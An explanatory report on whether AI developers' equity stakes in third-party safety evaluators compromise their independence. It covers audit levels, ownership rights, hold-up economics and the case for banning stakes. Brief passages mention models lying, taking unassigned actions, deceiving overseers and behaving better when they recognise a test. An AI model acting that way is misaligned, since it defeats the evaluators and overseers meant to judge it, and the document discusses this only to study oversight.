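# AI developers' equity stakes in third-party evaluators and the evaluators' independence

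## Evaluators, equity stakes and the meaning of independence

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI developer that test its models or examine its safety practices. Developers here are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. They use evaluators for their specialist knowledge and because outsiders may believe an evaluator's verdict more readily than the company's own. Some evaluators are start-ups that sell shares to raise money, and the buyers can include developers or their financial backers.

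An equity stake in an evaluator has ordinary business uses, such as letting an AI developer learn from the firm, work with it more closely and influence how it behaves. That influence is also a danger, because the firm judges AI developers and the investor is one of them. People in the field disagree about how much such stakes distort findings, and about how to respond if they do.

### What evaluators do

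In a typical evaluation, researchers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, some evaluations measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned. Evaluators may also review the developer's safety procedures. If a result is worrying, the developer can add safeguards, disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

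An evaluation that checks a developer against a standard is usually called an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the practice as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, by auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest it can rule out significant deception by the company. They think the upper two levels are not yet feasible and that current practice reaches only the lowest, so evaluators today must take much of what the company provides on trust.

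Much of an evaluator's work is interpretation, and two competent people can read the same results differently. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is difficult to draw conclusions that hold outside the specific settings of a test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. An evaluator with a reason to please the developer can choose the milder reading, or leave a doubtful line of inquiry for next time, without falsifying anything. Short deadlines make that easier. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the conditions for evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

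CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that most evaluators are non-profits. A prominent one is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which assesses frontier models and has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's own systems. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies. A non-profit has no shares to sell, so a developer cannot own part of it.

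Venture-backed start-ups sell shares, usually several times as they grow, and their investors hope to profit when someone buys the company or it goes public. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, is one such start-up, and Anthropic is among its investors.

Large consultancies have also entered the field. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes plans for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and to assess the models' alignment, or whether they behave as their makers intend. Accenture is publicly traded and so large that a developer could buy a few million dollars' worth of its shares without gaining noticeable influence. Its other business with Anthropic is a more obvious concern, since Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. Strategic stakes, which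 an operating company buys in another firm for business reasons beyond the financial return, are therefore mainly an issue with start-ups.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to embedded evaluators: outside teams with ongoing, employee-like access who verify that a developer keeps its safety commitments and who report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same that day in a post reprinted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four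 layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that it also lacks a common, government-appointed auditor and a single prescribed method of testing. In early December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each of these six very large companies thus had weeks to choose its own expert and independent outsiders from a field that the head of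 the non-profit Fathom told NPR consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### What a minority stake carries

A minority stake is a holding of less than half of a company's shares. Press reports usually give the size of the stake, but this is only a partial guide to the investor's influence, because shares carry several separate rights and investors in start-ups negotiate over them.

Cash-flow rights entitle a shareholder to part of the profits and part of the price if somebody buys the company. Control rights let a shareholder affect decisions through votes, board seats, and vetoes over particular steps such as a sale or a new issue of shares. Information rights are contractual rights to see accounts, plans or technical work. An investor without a board seat may get a board observer, who attends meetings and reads the papers but does not vote. A right of first refusal on a sale lets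 its holder buy the company, or the shares on offer, by matching the terms of any outside offer. Ordinary shares normally carry cash-flow rights and votes. The other rights mostly come from contracts that the investor signs when it invests.

Suppose an evaluator has 10 million shares, worth $10 each. Two developers each buy 500,000 shares, so each owns 5%. Developer A gets only the shares, while Developer B, whose money the evaluator needs more urgently, also gets additional terms.

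| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the stake | $5 million | $5 million |
| Proceeds if the firm sells for $200 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Votes | 5% | 5% |
| Board | No presence | One observer |
| Information | Annual accounts | Quarterly accounts, research and hiring plans |
| Veto | None | Over a sale or a new issue of shares |
| First refusal | None | May match any offer for the firm |

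Now suppose another company offers $200 million for the evaluator. Developer A casts its 5% of the votes, which matter only if the other shareholders split almost evenly, and receives $10 million if the sale goes through. Developer B learns of the offer when the board does, and can block the sale or match the price and buy the evaluator itself. A cautious bidder may never make an offer, because it would have to pay lawyers and accountants to investigate the firm, and Developer B could then buy it at the price the bidder had worked out.

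The difference matters long before any sale. If the founders want to raise more money next spring, they need Developer B's consent, and they know this while drafting a report on its latest model. Developer A can offer them only the hope of further investment. A limit of, say, 10% on developers' holdings would treat the two investors alike.

The cash-flow rights in this example give both developers a reason to want the evaluator to prosper, but the evaluator gains nothing from them when either developer does well. Any pressure on the evaluator comes from the vetoes, the presence in the boardroom and the next funding round.

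### Four ties that are easy to confuse

Arguments about "conflicts of interest" in this field often run together arrangements that work quite differently. Four need separating:

1. The developer owns part of the evaluator that judges it.
2. The developer owns part of an evaluator that judges its rivals.
3. The evaluator, or a member of its staff, owns shares in the developer.
4. The evaluator and the developer have a shared investor, a fund or person that owns part of both.

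When an AI developer owns part of a company that evaluates it, the fear is that the evaluator will be lenient to avoid offending a shareholder with the power to obstruct it or refuse it money.

The concern reverses when an evaluator assesses its shareholder's competitors. A harsh report on a rival could help the shareholder sell its own models, and information rights or a board seat could give it access to information about the rival's unreleased work. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would raise this concern if Goodfire assessed an OpenAI model. Developers worry about leaks even when no shares are involved. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded staff might carry proprietary information to competitors. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at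 the same time.

Evaluators' staff who hold shares in the developer have a direct financial interest in its success. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, consider this tie particularly likely because some of the people with the skills to assess models come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their equity until some time has passed. For example, an engineer who left a developer with $2 million in shares and now evaluates it would lose $100,000 if one of her findings lowered the developer's value by 5%. Anthropic's rule, given in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". The same document names financial and operational dependence as a further concern. The equity rule covers shares in the developer, not shares that the developer holds in the evaluator.

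A shared investor creates a tie between a developer and an evaluator even if neither owns any of the other. If a fund has $2 billion in the developer and $20 million in the evaluator, a report that lowers the developer's value by 2% costs the fund $40 million, twice its whole investment in the evaluator. On money alone, the fund would rather the evaluator closed than published that report. Whether the fund could act on that preference depends on the rights attached to its shares in the evaluator.

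One purchase can create several of these ties. A developer that buys a stake in an evaluation start-up with contracts across the industry becomes part-owner of a company that evaluates both it and its competitors. The remedies for these ties also differ. The engineer can sell her shares, or her employer can move her to other work, but an evaluator cannot make a fund sell its holding in a developer.

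### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if its ties to a developer do not affect its judgment. It is independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that they do.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independence in the first sense. It calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can exercise judgment on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from the organisations that supply the infrastructure for the tests. The condition on communication matters because an evaluator may reach its conclusions freely but be unable to share them.

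An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the other. A firm part-owned by a developer may judge that developer as severely as anyone would and still look compromised, while a firm with no visible ties may go easy on a developer because its staff have friends there or hope to work there. Independence in fact is also hard to observe, even from inside the firm, because people seldom notice themselves leaning towards a convenient conclusion.

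Readers cannot see the evidence behind the most important assessments, so they cannot check the evaluator's reasoning and have more reason to worry about its shareholders. Anthropic explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and pass on evidence and reasoned conclusions. Contracts can enforce this restriction. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Even METR, which has the widest access of Anthropic's evaluators, cannot publish everything it sees. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the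 redacted material. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need its approval to publish.

A reader in this position has only the verdict and what she knows about the evaluator, so she learns less from the verdict if she suspects bias. In an example with invented numbers, she initially thinks it 70% likely that a model's safeguards are sound. An honest evaluator would pass sound safeguards 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time, so a pass from one should raise her confidence to about 95% (0.63 divided by 0.66, by Bayes' rule). But if she knows that the developer owns part of the evaluator, she may think there is a 50% chance that the evaluator would pass anything the developer built. She would then expect sound safeguards to pass 95% of the time and flawed ones 55% of the time, and the same verdict would raise her confidence from 70% to only about 80%. Even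 if the evaluator was honest throughout, she loses most of the information in its report because she can't tell whether it was.

Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, alongside cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. METR already discloses ties that don't involve shares: it works from a research centre that also hosts developers' staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, doubts that the field could avoid such connections. He told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so they will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess.

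## The case that a stake helps the two firms work together

Companies have long bought shares in their suppliers and research partners, and economists who study the practice have mostly found that the partners do well. Their work suggests three ways a developer's stake in an evaluator might help. The two firms might be more willing to build tools and procedures that are useful only in their work together. The developer might learn from the evaluator's research. An investor who understands the work could also press the evaluator's managers to improve if they were running the firm badly.

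### Hold-up and hostages

Some investments are worth far more within one business relationship than outside it. An evaluator that wants to test a developer's internal models may have to write software for that developer's private interfaces, set up computers that meet its security rules, and give staff months to learn how the developer trains its models. Little of this helps the evaluator work for other clients.

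Once the evaluator has spent the money on its tools, the developer can demand a lower fee, or more work for the same fee. The evaluator will usually do better to give in than to abandon the tools. Economists call this hold-up. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) described the general problem, which they called post-contractual opportunistic behaviour, as one of the costs of buying from another firm instead of doing the work in-house. Most of the harm comes from suppliers that expect such treatment and so never build the tools.

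A contract that fixes the fee in advance can't fully solve this problem, because contracts for this kind of work are incomplete, meaning that they can't cover every circumstance that will matter. When an evaluator and a developer sign in January, neither knows what June's model will be able to do, which tests it will need, or whether the developer will have rebuilt the interface. The developer can keep to the agreed fee and still grant access late, or announce that the scope of the work has changed. A court would struggle to tell a genuine change of plan from a pretext.

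Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, looked at how firms make promises believable when specialised investments can't be undone. One way is to post a hostage, something of value that a firm stands to lose if it mistreats its partner. A hostage makes mistreatment more expensive and may compensate the victim, and a firm's willingness to post one suggests that it means to stay. A cash deposit that the evaluator keeps if the developer walks away would do all of this. Shares mainly make mistreatment more expensive, because part of whatever the developer extracts from the evaluator comes out of the value of its own holding.

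### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator must spend $6 million on tools that work only with one developer's models, and then $2 million running the tests. The results are worth $12 million to the developer. The project would leave the two firms $4 million better off in total.

Once the tools exist, the $6 million has been spent whether or not the firms reach a deal. They then bargain over the fee, because the contract could not specify the work. A deal is worth $10 million, which is the $12 million of results less the $2 million of running costs. If the two bargain equally well, the developer pays $7 million and each side gets $5 million of that value. This is $1 million less than the evaluator spent on the tools. Expecting this loss, the evaluator refuses the project.

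Now suppose the developer already owns 20% of the evaluator, having bought the shares at a fair price. An equal split still gives $5 million each to the developer and to the evaluator's other shareholders, but the developer now receives part of its gain through its shares. The fee that produces this split is $8.25 million. That leaves the evaluator with $6.25 million after running costs, and the developer's 20% share of this is $1.25 million. Together with the $3.75 million it gains directly, the developer receives $5 million. The evaluator comes out $250,000 ahead, so it builds the tools.

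| | No stake | 5% stake | 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $7.00 million | $7.26 million | $8.25 million |
| Left after running costs | $5.00 million | $5.26 million | $6.25 million |
| Cost of the tools | $6.00 million | $6.00 million | $6.00 million |
| Evaluator's profit | –$1.00 million | –$0.74 million | $0.25 million |
| Evaluator's decision | Refuses | Refuses | Agrees |

More generally, if the developer owns a fraction *s* of the evaluator, the evaluator has $5 million ÷ (1 – *s*) left after running costs. That covers the tools only if *s* is at least one-sixth, or about 17%. With a smaller stake, the developer bargains less hard, but the amount left still doesn't cover the tools.

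The firms could also solve this problem without equity by splitting the cost of the tools equally, since each would then spend $3 million to gain $5 million. (If the developer paid the whole $6 million, it would face the same problem, because the evaluator could claim half the proceeds of an investment it hadn't made.) But cost-sharing requires a bill that both sides can check. Much of the evaluator's investment is the time its staff spend learning one developer's systems, which is hard to itemise and easy to overstate. Equity works better when the investment is large, specific to one client and hard to document.

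### What happened when companies bought into their partners

Biotechnology resembles AI evaluation in that small research firms often work for a much larger company on projects whose results nobody can specify in advance. Gary Pisano applied Williamson's reasoning to the industry's alliances in *Using Equity Participation to Support Exchange* (1989). He found equity more common where the partners did research and development together and where one alliance covered several projects, which is where contracts have the most gaps. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that alliances with equity turn out better, and most alliances across industries involve no equity.

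In *Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships* (2000), Allen and Phillips examined the results of 402 cases from 1980 to 1991 in which a non-financial company acquired at least 5% of a listed US firm and kept the shares for at least two years. The median stake was 14%. In 150 cases, the two firms also had an alliance, a joint venture or another explicit business agreement, most often for research and product development. Allen and Phillips compared these with the other 252, in which the investor only held the shares.

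| | Stake with an alliance | Stake without one |
|---|---|---|
| Average abnormal share return around the announcement | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| Median change in operating cash flow | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Median change in investment | 58.4% | 13.3% |
| Average excess share return in the year before | 8.8% | 1.9% |

The returns around the announcement are for the firm whose shares the investor bought, and they cover 21 days. The investors' own share prices barely moved, which is unsurprising because the investors were much larger firms. Allen and Phillips measured the changes in cash flow and investment from the year before the purchase to the third year after it, scaled both by the firm's assets, and compared them with those of similar firms in the same industry.

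If stakes help because they reduce hold-up, they should help most where firms build unusual, specialised things. Consistent with this, Allen and Phillips found that among firms with an alliance, cash flow rose by 36.4% in industries that spend heavily on research and advertising, but by only 3% elsewhere. They also tested whether the investor's money explained the improvement, and found that firms short of cash before the purchase did no better afterwards than firms with plenty.

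However, the last row of the table shows that the firms that formed alliances were already outperforming in the year before the investor arrived, so investors may have chosen firms that would have done well anyway. Every firm in the sample also had a corporate shareholder, so the first group's better results could come entirely from the alliance. Allen and Phillips respond by citing earlier work by Chan and colleagues on alliances generally, presumably without large stakes, where share prices rose by just 0.6% on the announcement and operating performance did not change significantly. This comparison suggests that the shares matter, but the two samples differ in many other respects.

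Another explanation for the rise in investment does not depend on hold-up. *Corporate equity ownership, investment, and product market relationships* presents a model in which firms with complementary products have a reason to own each other's shares, and owning them leads both to invest more. Evaluation and AI models are plausibly complements, since a cautious bank or hospital is more likely to buy an AI model that a credible outsider has tested.

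Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006), in *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, studied customers that own stakes in their suppliers, as a developer does when it owns part of the evaluator it hires. Across more than 10,000 customer–supplier relationships, gaps in contracts and difficulties in raising finance both helped to explain where customers held equity. Relationships with equity lasted significantly longer than the rest. Minnick and Raman (2014) note that the study also found that customers with equity were more likely to sit on the supplier's board.

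A customer that expects to need a supplier for ten years has more reason to buy its shares, so the longer relationships may be a cause of the stakes as well as an effect. Duration is also an awkward measure of an evaluator's success. A developer might keep the same evaluator for years because its tests are good or because they are easy to pass.

Fee and colleagues concluded from the size of the holdings that many relationships work best when the stake stays below some limit. One theoretical reason comes from a model by Aghion and Tirole, cited by Allen and Phillips, in which a research unit wholly owned by its customer has less incentive to pursue new ideas because the customer will own the results. An evaluator is valuable largely because it thinks of tests that the developer's own staff did not, so a developer that wanted good evaluations would have a commercial reason to stop well short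 of buying the evaluator outright.

### What an investor can learn

Established companies also buy minority stakes in start-ups to learn what the start-ups know. This kind of investment, called corporate venture capital, made up about a fifth of all venture investment in the mid-2010s. An investor with information rights can read a start-up's research plans and send its own engineers to meetings, where they hear which approaches worked and which failed.

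A developer that hires an evaluator already receives the report on its own model. A stake might also let the developer see work it hasn't commissioned, such as methods still in development or early results that never reach a client.

In *When do firms undertake R&D by investing in new ventures?*, Dushnitsky and Lenox (2005) found that companies invested more in new ventures in industries with weak protection for intellectual property, where an outsider can more easily use what it learns (and where start-ups have most reason to fear a corporate investor). Companies were also more likely to invest if they had more cash flow and more absorptive capacity, which is the ability to recognise, understand and apply knowledge from outside. This ability comes mainly from doing similar research oneself.

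The two researchers also compared companies that made such investments with companies that did not. Dushnitsky told Knowledge at Wharton that the more corporate venture capital a company invested, the more patents it produced. The result held when the researchers weighted each patent by later citations. This correlation does not show that the investments led to the patents, because a company with excellent scientists might both patent a lot and be good at spotting start-ups.

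Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* offers more direct evidence about learning. Ma studied 381 corporate venture units that listed US companies started between 1980 and 2006. Companies tended to open a unit after their own innovation had deteriorated. A fall of one standard deviation in new patent applications raised the chance of opening one by about 26% relative to the average, and a similar fall in patent quality raised it by 34%. To check that bad management wasn't causing both the decline and the investment, Ma measured how far the older technology each company relied on had become outdated worldwide. Companies that relied on more outdated technology were also more likely to open a unit.

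The finding makes the link between investment and patents harder to interpret. Companies that begin investing after a bad spell may recover without help, and researchers who followed them would attribute part of an ordinary rebound to the start-ups.

Ma then looked at which start-ups the companies chose. A company was twice as likely to invest in a start-up when their technological closeness, measured by the types of patents they held, was one standard deviation higher. But among start-ups in equally close fields, companies preferred those that drew on different prior work. The chance of an investment fell by 40% when the overlap between the patents cited by each firm rose by one standard deviation. The companies seem to have looked for partners with specific knowledge they lacked, in fields they already understood.

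Parent companies appear to have used knowledge from the start-ups they invested in. After an investment, the parent became about 20 percentage points more likely to cite the start-up's patents than matched pairs of similar firms were, a difference that did not exist before the investment. Parents cited failed start-ups as well as successful ones, so the learning did not depend on the start-up's commercial success. They also hired new inventors, who concentrated on the new knowledge. Ma acknowledges that start-ups were not randomly assigned to investors. A company's decision to enter a new field might therefore explain both its investment in a start-up there and its citations of that start-up's patents.

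How closely the investor is involved also matters. *Knowledge Creation Through External Venturing*, a study of telecommunications equipment makers, found that when investors had little involvement, innovation rose with the number of investments up to a point and then declined. The pattern was different for heavily involved investors.

A developer that hopes to learn from an evaluator therefore needs staff who already do similar work. If its own team studies how models deceive their overseers, it can see at once why an evaluator's new test catches a case that its own tests missed. A developer without such a team would own shares in a firm whose research it couldn't use. The largest developers have these teams, so they can meet this condition. The other condition in Ma's result is harder to meet. The more an evaluator's methods resemble the developer's, the less the developer has to learn from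 it, and many evaluators hire from developers and publish in the same places as they do.

### Discipline and its tools

In corporate finance, discipline means an investor's power to make managers change course or to replace them. The founders of an evaluation start-up might hire too quickly, keep refining a test that newer models have made useless, or pursue research that interests only them. A shareholder with technical knowledge could notice these problems sooner than an ordinary fund would, but it would need rights that many shareholders lack to act on them.

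Board votes give an investor the most direct influence over an evaluator. Directors approve the budget and appoint the chief executive, so an investor with one of five seats can change a decision by persuading two other directors.

Under staged funding, an investor might commit $10 million but pay only $4 million at the start, with the rest due when the evaluator's tools pass an agreed trial. An evaluator that spends $500,000 a month has eight months to pass the trial before the first payment runs out. If the tools fail, the investor keeps the remaining $6 million, and the founders must find money elsewhere or shrink the firm. Robinson and Stuart found staged investment in all 126 contracts they studied, which funded early genomics research at small biotechnology companies. When the biotechnology company was still private, many of the contracts resembled venture capital deals, with preferred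 shares that the investor could convert into ordinary ones and, in some cases, a board seat.

Even an investor that has paid in full can refuse to take part in the next funding round. The start-up would lose that investor's money and also some other investors, who will wonder why a shareholder that knows the firm well has declined to buy more.

A small passive stake gives little of this power. Developer A from the earlier comparison, which holds 5% of the shares with no special terms, has paid in full, so it has no instalment to withhold. It may learn of problems from the annual accounts a year after they began. It could sell its shares in protest if the company were listed, but shares in a start-up are rarely easy to sell. It can still decline to invest again, though other investors will worry less about a refusal from a shareholder that knows so little.

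There is little evidence that corporate shareholders make good supervisors. In Allen and Phillips's sample, investors obtained a board seat in 59% of cases, and those firms showed no greater gains in profitability than the others. After adjusting for alliances and industry, Allen and Phillips found that investment grew less at firms where the corporate owner sat on the board. They suggest that close supervision may discourage managers from trying new things. Discipline has less support than collaboration or learning, and of the three effects it most requires the evaluator to fear its investor.

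### The rights that strategic investors obtain in AI

The fullest public account of strategic investors' rights in AI is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection regulator. It covers stakes in AI developers rather than evaluators. The commission used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. By the end of 2024, public reports put these investments at $13.75 billion, $8 billion and $2.55 billion respectively. The staff withheld many details to protect trade secrets and often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a given term.

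Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares, so they had no control by the usual measure, but their contracts gave them a good deal of access and influence. The table lists some of what at least one of them obtained, alongside a possible equivalent at an evaluator.

| Type of right | Obtained by at least one cloud company | Possible equivalent at an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Equity and a share of revenue | Part of the evaluator's profits or sale price |
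| Influence | Consultation, advance notice of important decisions, a board observer | A say in which tests the evaluator develops |
| Information | Customer numbers, weekly revenue trends, financial data | Sight of the evaluator's orders, including rivals' |
| Technology | Model specifications and development methods | Early use of new testing tools |
| People | Engineers working inside the partner company | Joint teams that build testing tools |
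| Priority | Treatment at least equal to that of other cloud companies | First call on the evaluator's time |

The documents show that investors wanted to learn from the companies they funded. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. One company in the study called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology and intellectual property. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024 and continued to receive information from OpenAI after the observer left.

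Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic also show the kind of collaboration that the theory of hold-up predicts. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. Anthropic worked with Amazon on the design of Amazon's AI chips, and a developer that writes its software for one company's chips has to rewrite part of it to use another's. In both cases a partner made an investment that would lose value if the relationship ended.

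Equity only partly explains these rights. The cloud companies were also selling computing power that the developers badly needed, and the developers promised to spend billions of dollars on it. An investor that offered only money might have gotten much less. The FTC staff were looking for risks to competition and did not measure whether the partnerships made anyone more productive.

### What evaluators might gain

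The argument applies best to the tools that evaluators use. Some methods require software that reads a model's internal calculations, and engineers need the developer's help to adapt it to each new model. Anthropic has a stake in Goodfire, a start-up that does this kind of work. A stake may also encourage a developer to help with tools that its competitors will use. Suppose the developer would have to lend engineers whose time costs $1 million, and the finished tool would save it only $500,000. The developer would have no commercial reason to help. But if the tool let the evaluator earn an extra $8 million from other clients, a developer with a 10% stake would gain $800,000 through its shares. Its total benefit would then be $1.3 million, which is more than the engineers' time would cost.

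Early access to models is a related benefit. Evaluators want to see a model weeks before its release, while developers worry about leaks and the staff time that support takes. In a long-term relationship, the evaluator can hire for a model it knows is coming, and the developer can set up secure access once and reuse it. The shares themselves do little to secure early access, because a few hundred thousand dollars in share value hardly matters to a company planning a major release. The agreement that accompanies the shares has to promise it. Two firms could sign such an agreement without any investment, but if the hold-up argument is right, the evaluator would have less reason to rely on it.

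A stake can also provide capital that an evaluator might struggle to raise elsewhere. The sector is small, and an ordinary venture fund may doubt that a firm with a handful of possible customers can grow fast enough to repay it. A developer might accept a lower return because it has other reasons to want the firm to exist. Fulghieri and Sevilir (2009) cite research by Chemmanur and Loutskina in which corporate investors financed young, risky firms that independent venture funds would not have backed. Allen and Phillips found no sign that money alone produced their results, but their firms were already listed on a stock exchange and could raise funds in ways that a start-up evaluator often can't.

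However, corporate investors don't always invest for the long term. The median venture unit in Ma's sample made new investments for about four years, and companies tended to stop once their own innovation recovered. If a developer has a temporary gap in its safety research when it buys shares in an evaluator, it might lose interest after filling the gap. Contracts can reduce this risk by committing the investor to later payments, provided that the payments don't depend on milestones the investor can interpret as it likes.

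None of these studies concerns a firm whose job is to judge its investor. A biotechnology company that pleases its largest shareholder has probably made a useful drug candidate, and a parts supplier that does so has probably delivered good parts on time, so profits, investment and repeat business are reasonable signs that a partnership is working. These signs are ambiguous for an evaluator, because a rise in cash flow after a developer buys a stake could come from better tools or from repeat orders by a client that liked its reports, and the accounts would look the same.

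## The case that a developer should own no part of its evaluator

Some researchers would remove this ambiguity by barring developers from owning any stake in evaluators. The best-known statement of this view is the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum, an industry group of research organisations, also publishes the AEF-1 standard. More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, also signed, as did staff of METR, SecureBio and the non-profit research lab Transluce. All signed in a personal capacity.

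### What the signatories ask for

The letter lists five conditions for embedded evaluations:

1. Developers should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak to the developer's board directly. Developers should redact only to protect certain critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
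4. Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that they can count on after publishing them.
5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

The first condition covers ownership. The signatories write that, at a minimum, embedded evaluators "should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies". Evaluators should also have no other significant commercial business with those companies and accept no reward that depends on what they find.

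The word "owned" is open to interpretation. Few people would say that a shareholder with 5% owns a company, and the letter gives no percentage, so a developer could read the clause as banning only majority stakes. The strict view, that a developer should hold no shares at all, goes further than the text, but the fourth condition gives it some support. An evaluator that needs a developer's money in its next funding round can't count on that money after a harsh report, and an investor can decline to buy more shares without explaining why.

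A ban would not hurt the signatories at non-profit evaluators, and it would handicap the start-ups that compete with those evaluators. But the heads of two companies, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, also signed, as did Hinton and Russell, who have no evaluation business to protect.

AFP reported the letter alongside that day's news that Anthropic would embed evaluators from Accenture. The arrangement gives Anthropic no ownership of Accenture, but it is hard to reconcile with the clause on other commercial business. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, the two companies already had a partnership under which 30,000 people would train on Anthropic's Claude models, and Accenture expected its work with its main AI partners to more than double in the coming year. The signatories treat ownership as one of several ties to avoid, without ranking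 it above the others.

### Discipline from the party being judged

The main argument for a ban concerns an investor's power to discipline managers. In the biotechnology alliances described earlier, the investor wanted a drug that worked, so a threat to withhold an instalment gave the research firm a reason to do better science. Clinical trials would eventually show whether the science had improved.

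An evaluator partly owned by a developer has to judge its own investor. The investor may be unhappy because the evaluator did poor work, or because it did good work and found something alarming. The evaluator can regain the investor's favour by improving its methods or by softening its conclusions, and softening them is usually easier. The people who rely on the verdict, such as regulators, customers and the public, would want the evaluator to resist this pressure, but they have no seat on its board. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

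The same staged funding contract can reward an evaluator for good work or penalize it for unwelcome findings. In the earlier example, an investor held back $6 million until the evaluator's tools passed an agreed trial. If the trial measures how many deliberately planted flaws the tools find, the money rewards good work. But a developer that invested on these terms would probably run the trial itself, because it has the models and the engineers. It could then withhold the money by deciding that a tool that found embarrassing flaws in its latest release gives too many false alarms.

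This argument is weaker for work that stays private. A developer that wants to find faults before its customers do has reason to buy a tool that finds them, and an evaluator that flatters it has sold it a bad product. Its pressure as a shareholder would then improve the tool. The stake becomes a problem when the developer shows the results to outsiders as a reason to trust it. A ban that covered only evaluators whose results are used this way would still allow most collaboration on testing tools, provided that no firm did both kinds of work.

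If developers can't own shares in their evaluators, someone else has to discipline a bad one. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for a federal agency, which can dismiss an incompetent one without asking the plant's owner. AI evaluators have no such employer, so the job falls to ordinary investors, donors and boards, who may understand the work less well than developers do.

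### Where influence can enter

Suppose an evaluator has six weeks to judge whether a new model could help an amateur break into a company's network. The model's developer owns 10% of the evaluator and holds one of its five board seats. Nobody at either firm intends to falsify anything.

The evaluator first chooses its tests. Suppose it has four, each with an independent 50% chance of exposing a serious weakness. If it runs all four, it has a 94% chance of finding the weakness. If the board has cut the budget for the two most expensive tests, that chance falls to 75%, though the published results would contain no errors in either case.

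The two firms must also agree on the scope of the work, such as whether the evaluator tests only the version that customers will use or also the version without safeguards that the developer's own staff use. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see. The firms therefore have to negotiate it, and in this example the developer has a representative on both sides of the negotiation.

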